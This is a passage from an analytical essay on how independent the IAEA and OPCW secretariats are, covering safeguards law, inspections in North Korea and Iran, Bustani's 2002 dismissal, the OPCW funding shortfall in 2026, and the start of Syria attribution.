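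Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors "shall have access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. But this applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements whose parties have requested safeguards, and the agreement that NPT members sign gives inspectors much less access. On a routine visit they may go "only to the strategic points", places in a plant that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance because measurements there show how material flows. The agreement also caps visits, at about two months of one inspector's time per year for a reactor.

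The Statute forbids the staff to take instructions "from any source external to the Agency". This protects them from any one government but not from a majority of the 35-member Board, which is part of the Agency. The same article puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board.

Inspectors report any breach they find to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. No vote is needed to forward it. The Board then decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, a much lower threshold than the 34 of 51 votes in the test ban treaty.

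| Clause | Key words | What the Secretariat can do alone | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection (model agreement) | "only to the strategic points" | Measure material, take samples and make some visits without notice | The state, which agrees the points beforehand and can turn down individual inspectors |
| Special inspection (model agreement) | "in agreement with the State" | Decide that a state's information is inadequate and ask for more access | The state, which can refuse, and the Board, which can then demand access |
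| Non-compliance (Statute) | "shall thereupon transmit the report" | Put a case before the Board | The Board, which alone finds a violation and informs the Security Council |
| Failure to verify (model agreement) | "not able to verify" | Tell the Board that it cannot rule out diversion | The Board, which can go to the Security Council on this ground alone |

The clause on failure to verify puts much of the burden of proof on the state. The Secretariat only has to show that it cannot tell whether anyone built a bomb or diverted uranium, which is easy to show when a state blocks inspectors. Most disputes about a safeguards agreement can go to arbitration, but the model agreement exempts this kind of Board finding, so no tribunal can overturn it.

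### Iraq, and the reading of one word

Iraq had signed such an agreement. Inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared but missed a secret nuclear weapons programme, which the agency and a special commission of the UN Security Council uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

Laura Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) attributes the narrow scope of the old safeguards to habit rather than law. The model agreement gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful use. The staff, however, had assessed each plant separately. They checked whether a declared research reactor was producing undeclared plutonium, but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. David Fischer's official history, which Dan Joyner quotes in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura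 Rockwood*, describes the old system as largely auditing.

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed the agency from 1981 to 1997, used the embarrassment over Iraq to press for more. He did not start with a new treaty. Over about a year the members settled the principle through a series of smaller decisions:

- In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory.
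- In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards.
- In June 1992 the Board acted on a report from Blix that Romania's former regime had broken its agreement. Romania's new government had volunteered the information.
- In September 1992 the General Conference called on members to co-operate with the year's decisions.

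None of these was hard to accept. South Africa had only just signed its agreement, and the Romanian regime had already fallen. The Board also took its two 1992 decisions through a chairman's summary, in which the chair states the sense of the meeting without a vote. Some states later argued that a summary is not a formal decision. Rockwood answers that the Board dealt with Iraq's violations in the same way.

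### The request to North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and within a month the government submitted a list of its nuclear material. It declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste stored at the same plant. The isotopes in the two should have matched if both came from one operation, but they did not. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix told the Security Council that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match", so there had to be other waste that matched the plutonium and other plutonium that matched the waste. The analysis indicated several operations and some undeclared plutonium, but could not show whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

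The staff looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. An unnamed third party supplied information about possible sites, and in September 1992 two officials visited two of them. The agency dropped one after the officials became convinced that it had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other they saw a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. Later pictures showed a third site, laid out like a waste store, being covered with earth and planted with trees.

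Blix first asked for an informal visit to the building and the covered site, which he thought North Korea would find less dramatic than a formal inspection. When that failed, officials in the Secretariat decided to request a special inspection, and Blix cabled the request on 9 February 1993. (One passage in Findlay gives the year as 2003, but a report the United Nations circulated in 1993 confirms Blix's date.) The agency had never before asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site. The Board did not meet until two weeks after the cable.

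At that meeting the staff showed the Board the laboratory results and satellite pictures in closed session. On 25 February the Board backed the request without a vote. North Korea refused, citing a US–South Korean military exercise and a state of "semi-war", and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. The resolution published by the IAEA bases this finding on "the Report of the Director General". The Board also found that the agency could not rule out diversion, and sent the case to the Security Council.

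China was North Korea's ally and sat on the Board, yet in February neither it nor any other member insisted on a vote. This is stronger evidence of technical authority than China's praise for the test ban secretariat in 2026. The Secretariat had little influence on North Korea itself. It did not get the samples it asked for, and North Korea later tested six nuclear devices.

### Laboratories, people and money

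The North Korean case depended on isotope analysis that most members could not have done themselves. Findlay notes that the IAEA has by far the largest staff of the three weapons inspectorates and the most sophisticated verification system, with remote monitoring, satellite imagery and advanced sample analysis. Only several hundred of its roughly 2,500 employees work on safeguards, while many of the others work on nuclear power, medicine and farming. The agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, and sends samples to a network of laboratories in member states. When several laboratories test the same material, it is harder for a government to dismiss a result as one laboratory's mistake.

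The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff "to a minimum", and most inspectors face the seven-year limit described earlier, but some officials stay much longer. Rockwood worked in the legal office from 1985 to 2013 and was responsible for the legal side of safeguards. Mohamed ElBaradei headed that office from 1984 to 1993 and the whole agency from 1997 to 2009. So the lawyers who argued for the wider reading of the agreements were still at the agency to defend it decades later, after most of the inspectors and diplomats of 1993 had moved on.

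Governments also lend the agency "cost-free experts", whom they continue to pay. These experts bring rare skills, such as knowledge of how a weapons laboratory works, which come mainly from countries that have such laboratories. A state under inspection can reject any individual inspector, but not the analyst in Vienna who interprets the samples.

Members share most of the cost of safeguards, which the Statute counts among the expenses they must cover through assessed contributions. Voluntary contributions go into a general fund that the Board controls with the General Conference's approval. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, so a little over a third of the votes can block the staff's funding, while it takes more than half to block a finding of non-compliance.

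The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The agency has the same two-year rule on arrears as the test ban treaty, so the United States could owe almost half of a year's regular budget and still vote.

### A power the staff hardly use

The IAEA has rarely used special inspections, though they seem to be the Secretariat's most formidable power because it can request one on its own judgement. The agency carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation, asked North Korea for another in 1993, and has made almost no use of the power since. In a memoir that Joyner quotes, ElBaradei called special inspections "arduous to invoke".

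The wording of the model agreement is part of the explanation. The agency and the state must "consult forthwith", and inspectors get extra access only if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access essential and urgent, but inspectors still cannot enter without the state's co-operation. In effect, the Secretariat has a right to request access in a way that ensures refusal has consequences for the state.

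Thirty-one days after Blix's cable requesting a special inspection, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty that gave inspectors their access. A Director General considering such a request today has to weigh access to one unseen building against the risk of losing access to every other site in the country where inspectors already work. Because the agency so rarely requests special inspections, a request also looks like an accusation, which makes the next Director General more reluctant to send one.

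Informal visits and consultations can produce the same access with less confrontation, and Blix tried them first. The threat of a special inspection may be one reason some states agree to them. If so, the number of formal requests understates the power's effect, but the count alone does not show how often the threat has worked.

### The 1997 protocol and the state-level concept

At the end of 1993 the Board asked the Secretariat for a full set of stronger measures, and the staff began work under the name Programme 93+2. They thought the existing agreements already allowed some of the measures, above all assessing a country's nuclear activities as a whole, so these could start at once. The rest needed new legal authority and became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

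The protocol gives inspectors routine access to more information and more places, including any building on a nuclear site and factories that make parts for enrichment plants. They no longer need to invoke a special inspection to see these. But each country chooses whether to accept it. If a country does, and the staff conclude that its declarations are correct and complete, they can make fewer ordinary visits. Inspections of a power reactor might fall from four a year to one. The agency needed such savings because its workload was growing while the safeguards budget was not.

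The Secretariat gradually extended this way of working. In 2002 it presented the Board with a framework for tailoring inspections to each country that had earned the favourable conclusion. A 2005 report called the approach the "state-level concept" and announced that it would eventually cover all countries with comprehensive agreements. The Board "took note", a phrase that means neither approval nor disapproval, and the staff went ahead.

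In 2012 Russia objected to the State-level concept. It had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Other members shared some of its concerns. They feared that the staff would make political judgements about countries, wanted a definition of "safeguards-relevant information", and asked what authority the Secretariat had to apply the concept without the approval of the Board or the General Conference. Yukiya Amano, the Director General, answered with an eleven-page report in August 2013. The Board took note of it, but the criticism continued, and Amano promised a longer document. He issued it a year later, with an assurance that the concept created no new rights or obligations, and the Board took note again.

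Rockwood and Joyner disagreed about the underlying legal question. Rockwood's case rests on the word "all" in the agreement. The drafters of 1970–71 considered and rejected a proposal to confine inspection to "the material reported upon by the state concerned". She also cites the Board's decisions of 1991–93, made before anyone had drafted a protocol. On her account, the protocol gave the agency better tools for a duty it already had. She calls it "disingenuous" to accept that the staff may follow up signs of undeclared material but not look for them, and recalls Blix's story of a man who searches for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

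Joyner points to the words that follow "applied" in the same sentence, "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Those terms describe in detail how to check declared material, and they provide only special inspections for anything else. He argues that an agency's authority extends only as far as its tools, and that no state would knowingly have agreed to unlimited searches. He says that if Rockwood were right, a country that accepted the protocol would reduce the agency's powers, because the protocol limits where inspectors may go. He also denies that the Board can settle the matter, because each agreement is a treaty between the agency and one state, and the Board represents only the agency.

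Joyner is right that the practice changed after 1991, and his point about the Board is serious. But he wrongly attributes to Rockwood the claim that the agency has unlimited access. She concedes that the ordinary agreement has "limited tools". Both accept that the agency can pursue undeclared material through a special inspection. They still disagree about whether the staff may collect and compare information about a whole country, and withhold a favourable finding until their doubts are settled.

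Rockwood's reading fits the text better on that narrower question. The Board may act when the agency cannot verify material "required to be safeguarded", which is a wider category than material a state has declared. Staff also don't need anyone's consent to study satellite images in Vienna. The exemption from arbitration gives the Board the final say in practice, even if Joyner is right about the law.

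Neither side won outright, but the outcome favoured the Secretariat. Amano kept the concept, and his critics got a written promise that it changed nothing, which both sides could quote. The loose wording of 1972 had allowed the staff to widen their work over two decades without seeking an amendment, so members could later complain, with some justice, that they had never been asked to approve the expansion.

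### Information from intelligence services

Staff who assess a whole country want information from outside it, and some of the most useful comes from rival governments. A clause in the Statute could cover this, since it says that each member "should make available" information that it judges helpful to the agency. But the clause is in an article on scientific exchange, which also requires the agency to make what it receives under the clause available in an accessible form, and intelligence is not shared that way. The model agreement does not mention information from third parties.

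This gap gave members good reason to ask in 2012 what counted as safeguards-relevant information. Findlay reports that the Secretariat has felt obliged to examine Israeli information about past nuclear work in Iran. Israel, an IAEA member that never joined the NPT, was supplying evidence against a party to the treaty.

The North Korean case suggests how the staff can use information from governments without serving the supplier's interests. They had found a mismatch in their own samples before they turned to the outside information, and they dropped a site when a visit convinced them it was harmless. Their independent measurements gave the Board a reason to believe the pictures. Such checks protect against false leads, but a government can still steer the agency's attention by handing over genuine files on its enemies and none on its friends.

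### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, for failing for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, so the Board relied on the ordinary safeguards agreement, and thus on the reading of it that Rockwood defended and Joyner rejected.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. Iran's foreign minister accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General since 2019, of directly facilitating both the resolution and the bombing. A campaign of that size takes more than a day to plan, so the vote can at most have supplied a justification or affected the timing. During the war, Grossi also told interviewers that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The attackers did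 not need the Secretariat's agreement, and the episode shows how little control it has over how states use its reports.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has estimated that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. They have been unable to do so since June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran disclosed just before the war. They had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began.

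The United States and Israel began striking Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader. In September Iran rejected routine inspections during continuing attacks as "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed.

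The agency considers access "Iran's legal obligation", as Grossi put it in Al-Monitor's report on his October appearance before the Security Council, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Under the model agreement, if a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" require limits on access, it and the agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job. This clause supports the agency's offer of "technical and gradual measures" better than it supports an open-ended refusal. But its drafters wrote it for a state that limits access to its own plants, and it gives little guidance when a member of the Board has bombed them.

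*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026. The four cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that faulting Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

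His complaint has some force against the Board, where a government that ordered the strikes helps judge the consequences, but less against the staff, who would have to report unverified uranium whoever had caused the gap in verification. Iran has a more practical grievance about secrecy. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency that others must not disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. The confidential report that recorded this concern reached the Associated Press the same day the agency sent it to member states.

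None of these complaints is about the American share of the agency's budget. The agency does depend on that money, and the Trump administration's cuts have hit other parts of the UN hard, so a threat to withhold dues would be credible. But the agency's demand for access follows from its agreement with Iran, and a Secretariat funded by someone else would have had to make the same demand. Funding would matter more if the staff's findings embarrassed Washington.

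Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General raises a more immediate doubt. The Security Council recommends a candidate for the post, and any of its five permanent members can veto the choice. Three of them, the United States, Britain and France, pressed Iran at the November Board meeting. Grossi needs the goodwill of all five, including Russia and China, while his staff report on matters that divide them. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government newspaper, he has promised to act independently at the UN, as he maintains he does at the IAEA.

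If the Director General has tried to please the Security Council's permanent members, he has not succeeded. In the Council's straw poll for UN secretary-general on 30 November, he received seven votes of encouragement and eight of discouragement, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballot is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which three opposed him or whether his work on Iran affected the vote. There is no sign that he changed a finding to win votes. But a government that dislikes one of his reports can now cite his candidacy as a reason to doubt it, and the IAEA Statute bars him from taking instructions but not from seeking another post while he serves.

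## The chemical weapons secretariat's head and its money: 2002 and 2026

A rule against taking instructions from governments does little to protect the head of a secretariat if those governments can dismiss them. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, less than a year into his second term as Director-General. The United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, had demanded his removal. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but by then his successor was in office. In 2026 the OPCW ran short of money again, mostly because the United States had not paid its dues in full.

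The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its Technical Secretariat consists of the Director-General, inspectors and other scientific and technical staff. They verify that members destroy their declared chemical weapons, and they inspect chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones.

Two paragraphs of the treaty's Article VIII protect the staff much as the test ban treaty does. Under paragraph 46, the Director-General and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government" and are "responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council". Paragraph 47 requires member states to respect the international character of the staff's duties and not to try to influence the staff. The treaty sets out how the Conference appoints a Director-General but has no rule on removing one.

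### How the members removed José Bustani

In May 2000, a year before Bustani's first term ended, the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. Bustani later said the United States had proposed the early renewal. The organisation's lawyers said some members already had doubts about his management and agreed only because there was no other candidate. The treaty limits a Director-General to two terms, so members could no longer influence him with the prospect of a third.

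The letters in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) give Bustani's account of what followed. In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall him, and Brazil replied that it had no say in the matter. On 28 February they told Bustani directly that he should resign. He refused and offered talks, which the United States turned down. He argued that the approach to Brazil broke paragraph 47 and that the demand to resign broke paragraph 46. The first argument is stronger because the request treated an international official as Brazil's employee, whereas a demand that someone leave a job is not clearly an "instruction" about how to do it.

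In March the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani, but the motion failed. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, the first in the OPCW's history, and on 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect. *Judgment No. 2232*, the Administrative Tribunal's 2003 ruling on his case, records the vote counts.

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
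|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Majority required | Two thirds of all 41 members | Two thirds of those voting for or against |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |

The motion to dismiss Bustani would have failed again under the Council's voting rule. In the Council an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, whereas in the Conference abstentions were not counted. The 48 states that voted to dismiss him were fewer than half of the 98 that voted or abstained, and a third of the 145 members. Nearly three weeks before the vote, Bustani had warned foreign ministers that abstaining would help the motion.

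### The charges and Bustani's answer

Brugger (2002) set out the American case in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*. The State Department blamed Bustani for a financial crisis so severe that the OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections that year. It accused him of undermining the Executive Council and of threatening punitive inspections at industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. It also objected that he had offered his inspectors to the UN agencies dealing with Iraq against members' wishes. One US official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his deputy, the Australian John Gee.

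Bustani answered that auditors had never reported mismanagement, and that every chief financial officer since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington. He said inspections had fallen because members approved budgets that were too small and then paid late. He defended trying to bring Iraq into the treaty as part of the mandate the Conference had given him. After the vote, he said that people in Washington had found him "too independent".

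Both sides agreed that inspections had been cut. The papers the OPCW circulated support Bustani's account of the cause in some detail, though he wrote them in his own defence. The budget's income included the fees that countries owed for inspectors to watch them destroy their weapons. In 2000 one country destroyed less than planned, so the inspections didn't take place and the fees never arrived. In 2001 many members paid late, and the financial rules let the secretariat spend only the cash it had. It spent €56 million of the €59.6 million due. When the remaining €3.6 million arrived, it would go back to the members as a "surplus", because staff could not spend it on the previous year's work.

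Under such a rule, paying late has much the same effect as cutting the budget, even if nobody intends it. By December 2001 the secretariat had 44 vacant posts. American arrears in the spring of 2002 were €1.6 million, less than half the sum that had arrived too late to use, so they can't explain the whole shortage. Bustani emphasized the budget itself more, saying that "one Member State" had fixed the ceiling for 2002 without explaining the figure. He said most members had wanted a larger increase.

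This evidence weakens the charge of financial mismanagement, but not the complaints about Bustani's conduct. If he threatened to use inspections as punishment, that was a serious abuse of the secretariat's power. He defended the secretariat's right to choose which plants to inspect, arguing that states with too much say could predict when inspectors would come. That is a sound argument for leaving the choice to staff, and it makes any misuse of the choice more damaging.

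### Whether the threat over dues decided the vote

Bustani wrote that the United States had threatened not to pay its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. After the vote that removed Bustani, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of its arrears. This fits deliberate pressure better than ordinary lateness, because a government short of cash for its own reasons would have no reason to pay sooner once he was gone.

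It is harder to show that the threat changed votes. Many European countries and other American allies supported the motion, as did India. Some may have feared for the organisation's funds, while others may have agreed with the criticism or wanted to stay on good terms with the United States. Seven countries voted against the motion, namely Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

The tribunal also did not settle Bustani's claim that members had given in to a financial threat. It decided the case on other grounds, though it wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the insistent request of the United States.

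### What the tribunal decided

International organisations are generally immune from employment claims in national courts, so their staff take these disputes to special tribunals. The OPCW had accepted the jurisdiction of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and Bustani filed a complaint there in July 2002.

The OPCW argued that the Administrative Tribunal had no power to hear the Director-General's case. Its staff rules gave a right of appeal to "staff members", and the OPCW reasoned that the Director-General could not be one because staff members were subject to his authority. The tribunal disagreed, partly because paragraph 46 puts the Director-General and the staff under the same duty of independence. It therefore concluded that both were international civil servants with a right to a judge.

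The OPCW also argued that staff could challenge only administrative decisions, and that this one was political. The judges answered that ending one official's appointment early is an administrative act, even when the motives are political or an organisation's highest body does it. They also excused Bustani from first using the internal appeals board, which he had set up and whose advice would have gone to his successor.

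On the merits, the tribunal accepted that the members had convened the special session correctly, but it found the Conference's only stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in the Director-General, extremely vague. It also objected to the procedure, because Bustani had replied to the American charges but no independent body had heard his defence.

The judges also called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for both the organisations and the officials. A fixed term protects that independence only if the members cannot end it whenever they like. The judges said that grave misconduct might justify dismissal in an exceptional case, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body.

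The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his salary and most allowances up to 12 May 2005, less anything he had already received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he meant to give to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries.

The tribunal's judgment did not put Bustani back in office. The members had found a replacement within about two months of the vote to remove him, and the tribunal delivered its judgment in public on 16 July 2003, almost fifteen months after that vote. By then, reinstating Bustani would have meant removing a second Director-General who had done nothing wrong, and Bustani did not ask to be reinstated.

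### The objection that this was a political act

The OPCW's argument about political decisions is stronger than the judges' short answer suggests. Paragraph 46 makes the Director-General responsible to the Conference and the Council, which usually means that those bodies can act when they lose confidence in him. A Director-General has to negotiate budgets and persuade governments to admit inspectors, and he may be unable to do either once most members want him gone, even without misconduct. The treaty gives the Conference broad power to deal with questions about the secretariat, and no clause forbids a dismissal. The judges relied on Bustani's contract and on general principles of international civil service law, so a tribunal for staff disputes limited what the representatives of 145 states could do.

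The treaty already gives members a regular chance to replace a Director-General they have lost confidence in, since they choose one every four years. If they can also dismiss a Director-General at any time for any reason, their promise in paragraph 47 not to influence the staff does little to protect the person in that post. Under the ruling, the Conference could still set policy and dismiss a Director-General for cause.

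The finding on procedure is easier to defend than the suggestion that only grave misconduct can justify dismissal. The United States had accused a named official of specific failings, and a fair hearing would have tested those accusations. The treaty's text neither supports nor excludes a requirement of grave misconduct.

Whichever view is right, the ruling only weakly restrains a determined government. The OPCW had to pay Bustani a few years' salary for dismissing him, and all its members shared that cost, including the seven that had voted to keep him.

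A protection that works before a dismissal takes effect would be stronger. The Conference can appoint a Director-General only on the Council's recommendation, and Bustani argued that it needed the same recommendation to remove one. Under such a rule, the failed vote in March would have ended the matter. The members could also require an independent panel to hear the charges first, or count the votes as a share of all members rather than of those voting. But each of these rules would make it harder to remove an incompetent head, and members who cannot dismiss a head can still refuse to fund the secretariat. UNESCO took a more modest step in 1999 when it wrote the tribunal's jurisdiction into its Director-General's contract, which gives the head a clear right to sue but does not keep them in office during the case.

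### The unpaid dues of 2026

Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, had recently become Director-General when she told the members on 23 November 2026 that the OPCW was in a "precarious situation". It was missing about €20 million, nearly a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year. She had already told staff that the largest contributor had not paid in full, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

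Dallafior ordered every unit of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December in order to take stock and revise the plans for 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). If the arrears did not arrive very soon, she would also have to suspend planned operations from 1 January to avoid defaulting on the organisation's obligations, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The work at risk included destroying leftover munitions in Syria. In early December it was still unclear whether the pause had taken full effect or whether Washington had paid.

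The United States had paid about a fifth of its 2026 dues by October, according to unnamed Washington Post sources cited in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). Prime, a Russian business news agency, puts those dues at about $90 million, but that is roughly the OPCW's entire budget. If the American share is still 22 percent, its dues are about €18 million, of which €14 million to €15 million was unpaid. Other members would then owe about €5 million, which on its own would be a nuisance but would not stop most operations.

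The funding gap in 2026 is much larger than the one in Bustani's time. In 2001, about 6 percent of the money due to the OPCW arrived too late to use. If the rule on late payments still works as Bustani described it, an American payment in 2027 would clear the debt but would not restore the work the secretariat dropped in 2026.

Some late American payments have ordinary causes. The American budget year begins in October and the OPCW's in January, and Congress may approve money late. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* noted that the United States had at times fallen behind before. The American contribution changes from year to year with the euro's exchange rate and the cost of inspections.

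But when the Post asked about the shortfall, the State Department replied that it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can spend American taxpayers' money responsibly, and that it supports the mission but wants the organisation to be as effective as possible within its budget. It did not cite the calendar as a reason. The reply suggests that officials chose to withhold the money. The size of the budget is an unlikely reason, because a year earlier the United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) had supported a budget with "Zero Nominal Growth", meaning no increase even for inflation.

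A government can deliberately withhold money without trying to change what inspectors report. In 2002 the United States wanted the secretariat's head removed and offered to pay faster once he had gone. No comparable demand has come to light in 2026. Stricker reported in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that the United States was also limiting funds to a second weapons verification agency, even though the State Department had said that both agencies directly advanced American security. This looks more like a general reluctance to pay international bodies than a punishment for something the chemical weapons staff had found.

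When dues go unpaid, inspections are lost almost regardless of the motive. Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the loss of American money was endangering the work of finding and destroying chemical weapons, which the United States had long supported. Withholding dues is a poor way to punish a single finding, because it also stops work that the payer wants done. The motive matters more for the secretariat's independence, because a Director-General who knows that the largest payer wants a particular official or report gone can restore the budget by giving way. In 2026 Dallafior has no obvious concession to make, but she still has reason to avoid quarrels with Washington while the bill is unpaid.

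The treaty gives her little leverage in return. As under the test ban treaty, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions. If the United States had no older debts, its partial payment for 2026 would allow it to pay nothing for 2027 and still keep its vote.

### The seven-year limit on staff

The OPCW also loses staff by design, because it applies a seven-year limit on service more rigidly than the other two weapons inspectorates do. The limit brings in new people, and it also keeps officials from staying long enough to outlast the diplomats who supervise them, which some of the nuclear inspectorate's lawyers did.

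If everyone stayed for the full seven years and start dates were evenly spread, one seventh of the staff would leave each year, and the average official would have served for three and a half years. Since some people leave early, the real average would be lower. This turnover matters more in an office that needs people who have handled nerve agents or dismantled chemical munitions than in one that can hire from a large profession. Few people have that experience, and most gained it in a national weapons or defence programme. The seven-year limit therefore makes the secretariat depend more on the governments that train replacement inspectors.

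The seven-year limit has a mixed effect on independence. An official who cannot stay has less reason to please the organisation's managers or the members that control its budget, but more reason to please the next employer, which may well be the official's own government. The rule also does not guarantee anyone seven years. In Bustani's time staff worked on shorter contracts, and an internal board advised on each renewal, which was sometimes for only one year. The tribunal's argument that a fixed term protects an official therefore applies less well to an inspector, whose contract may come up for renewal several times before the limit.

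A shortage of money makes the tenure limit more harmful. An organisation with permanent staff can stop hiring for a year and keep most of its experienced people. At the OPCW, a one-year hiring freeze would leave about a seventh of the posts empty, and the people leaving would be the most experienced. Money that arrives the following year can pay for new inspectors, but they will need training, and the colleagues who could have taught them will have left.

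## The chemical weapons secretariat in Syria: from finding facts to naming culprits

In June 2018, sixteen years after dismissing José Bustani, the OPCW's members told its Technical Secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, its own inspectors could report that someone had used chlorine or sarin, but not who. Diplomats use the term attribution for an official finding of who carried out a prohibited act. The members assigned this task by majority vote, without amending the treaty. Russia, China and India voted against it.

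### Two teams that started with Syria's consent

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier, 2018) describes how the United States and Russia pressed Syria to join while Western governments threatened military strikes. Other states then removed and destroyed about 1,300 tons of Syria's chemical agents.

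In April 2014 the Director-General, the Turkish diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü, created two teams of secretariat staff. One checks whether Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons is accurate and complete, as the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* explains. In its first year, that team held five rounds of talks with the Syrian government. During 2014 Syria admitted to a twelfth production facility and three more research sites, according to the Stockholm arms research institute SIPRI.

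The other team, the Fact-Finding Mission, investigates reports that someone has used toxic chemicals. When Üzümcü announced it to the Executive Council on 29 April, Syria had already agreed to receive it and to provide security in areas under government control (OPCW, 2014). The treaty's formal procedure for investigating alleged use starts with a member state's request. Üzümcü did not wait for one, but he needed the consent of a government whose own forces were under suspicion.

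The Council endorsed the mission only after it had produced results. By February 2015 its inspectors had found, "with a high degree of confidence", that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in three Syrian villages. In a decision published by the OPCW (2015), the Council expressed serious concern, supported further work, and noted that the mission's task did not include identifying who was responsible. The vote was 40 to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Forty-Eighth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2015). Russia, Syria's ally, voted in favour, and only Iran voted against. The vote is good evidence of technical authority, although governments can more easily accept a finding that names no culprit.

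In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The Fact-Finding Mission had to give the mechanism full access to its evidence, including medical records and interview tapes. The mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State for two. Its head, Edmond Mulet, complained in July 2017 that his inspectors were under massive political pressure.

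Russia, Syria and Iran called the reports biased. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, recounts that Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal in November 2017, after the mechanism had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Western governments had themselves declined to support Russia's proposals for a mechanism that could also work outside Syria.

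### A vote that abstentions could not stop

Eleven countries led by the United Kingdom asked for a special session of the Conference, where no state has a veto. Besides Syria, they were responding to the March 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, an attack that Britain blamed on Russia.

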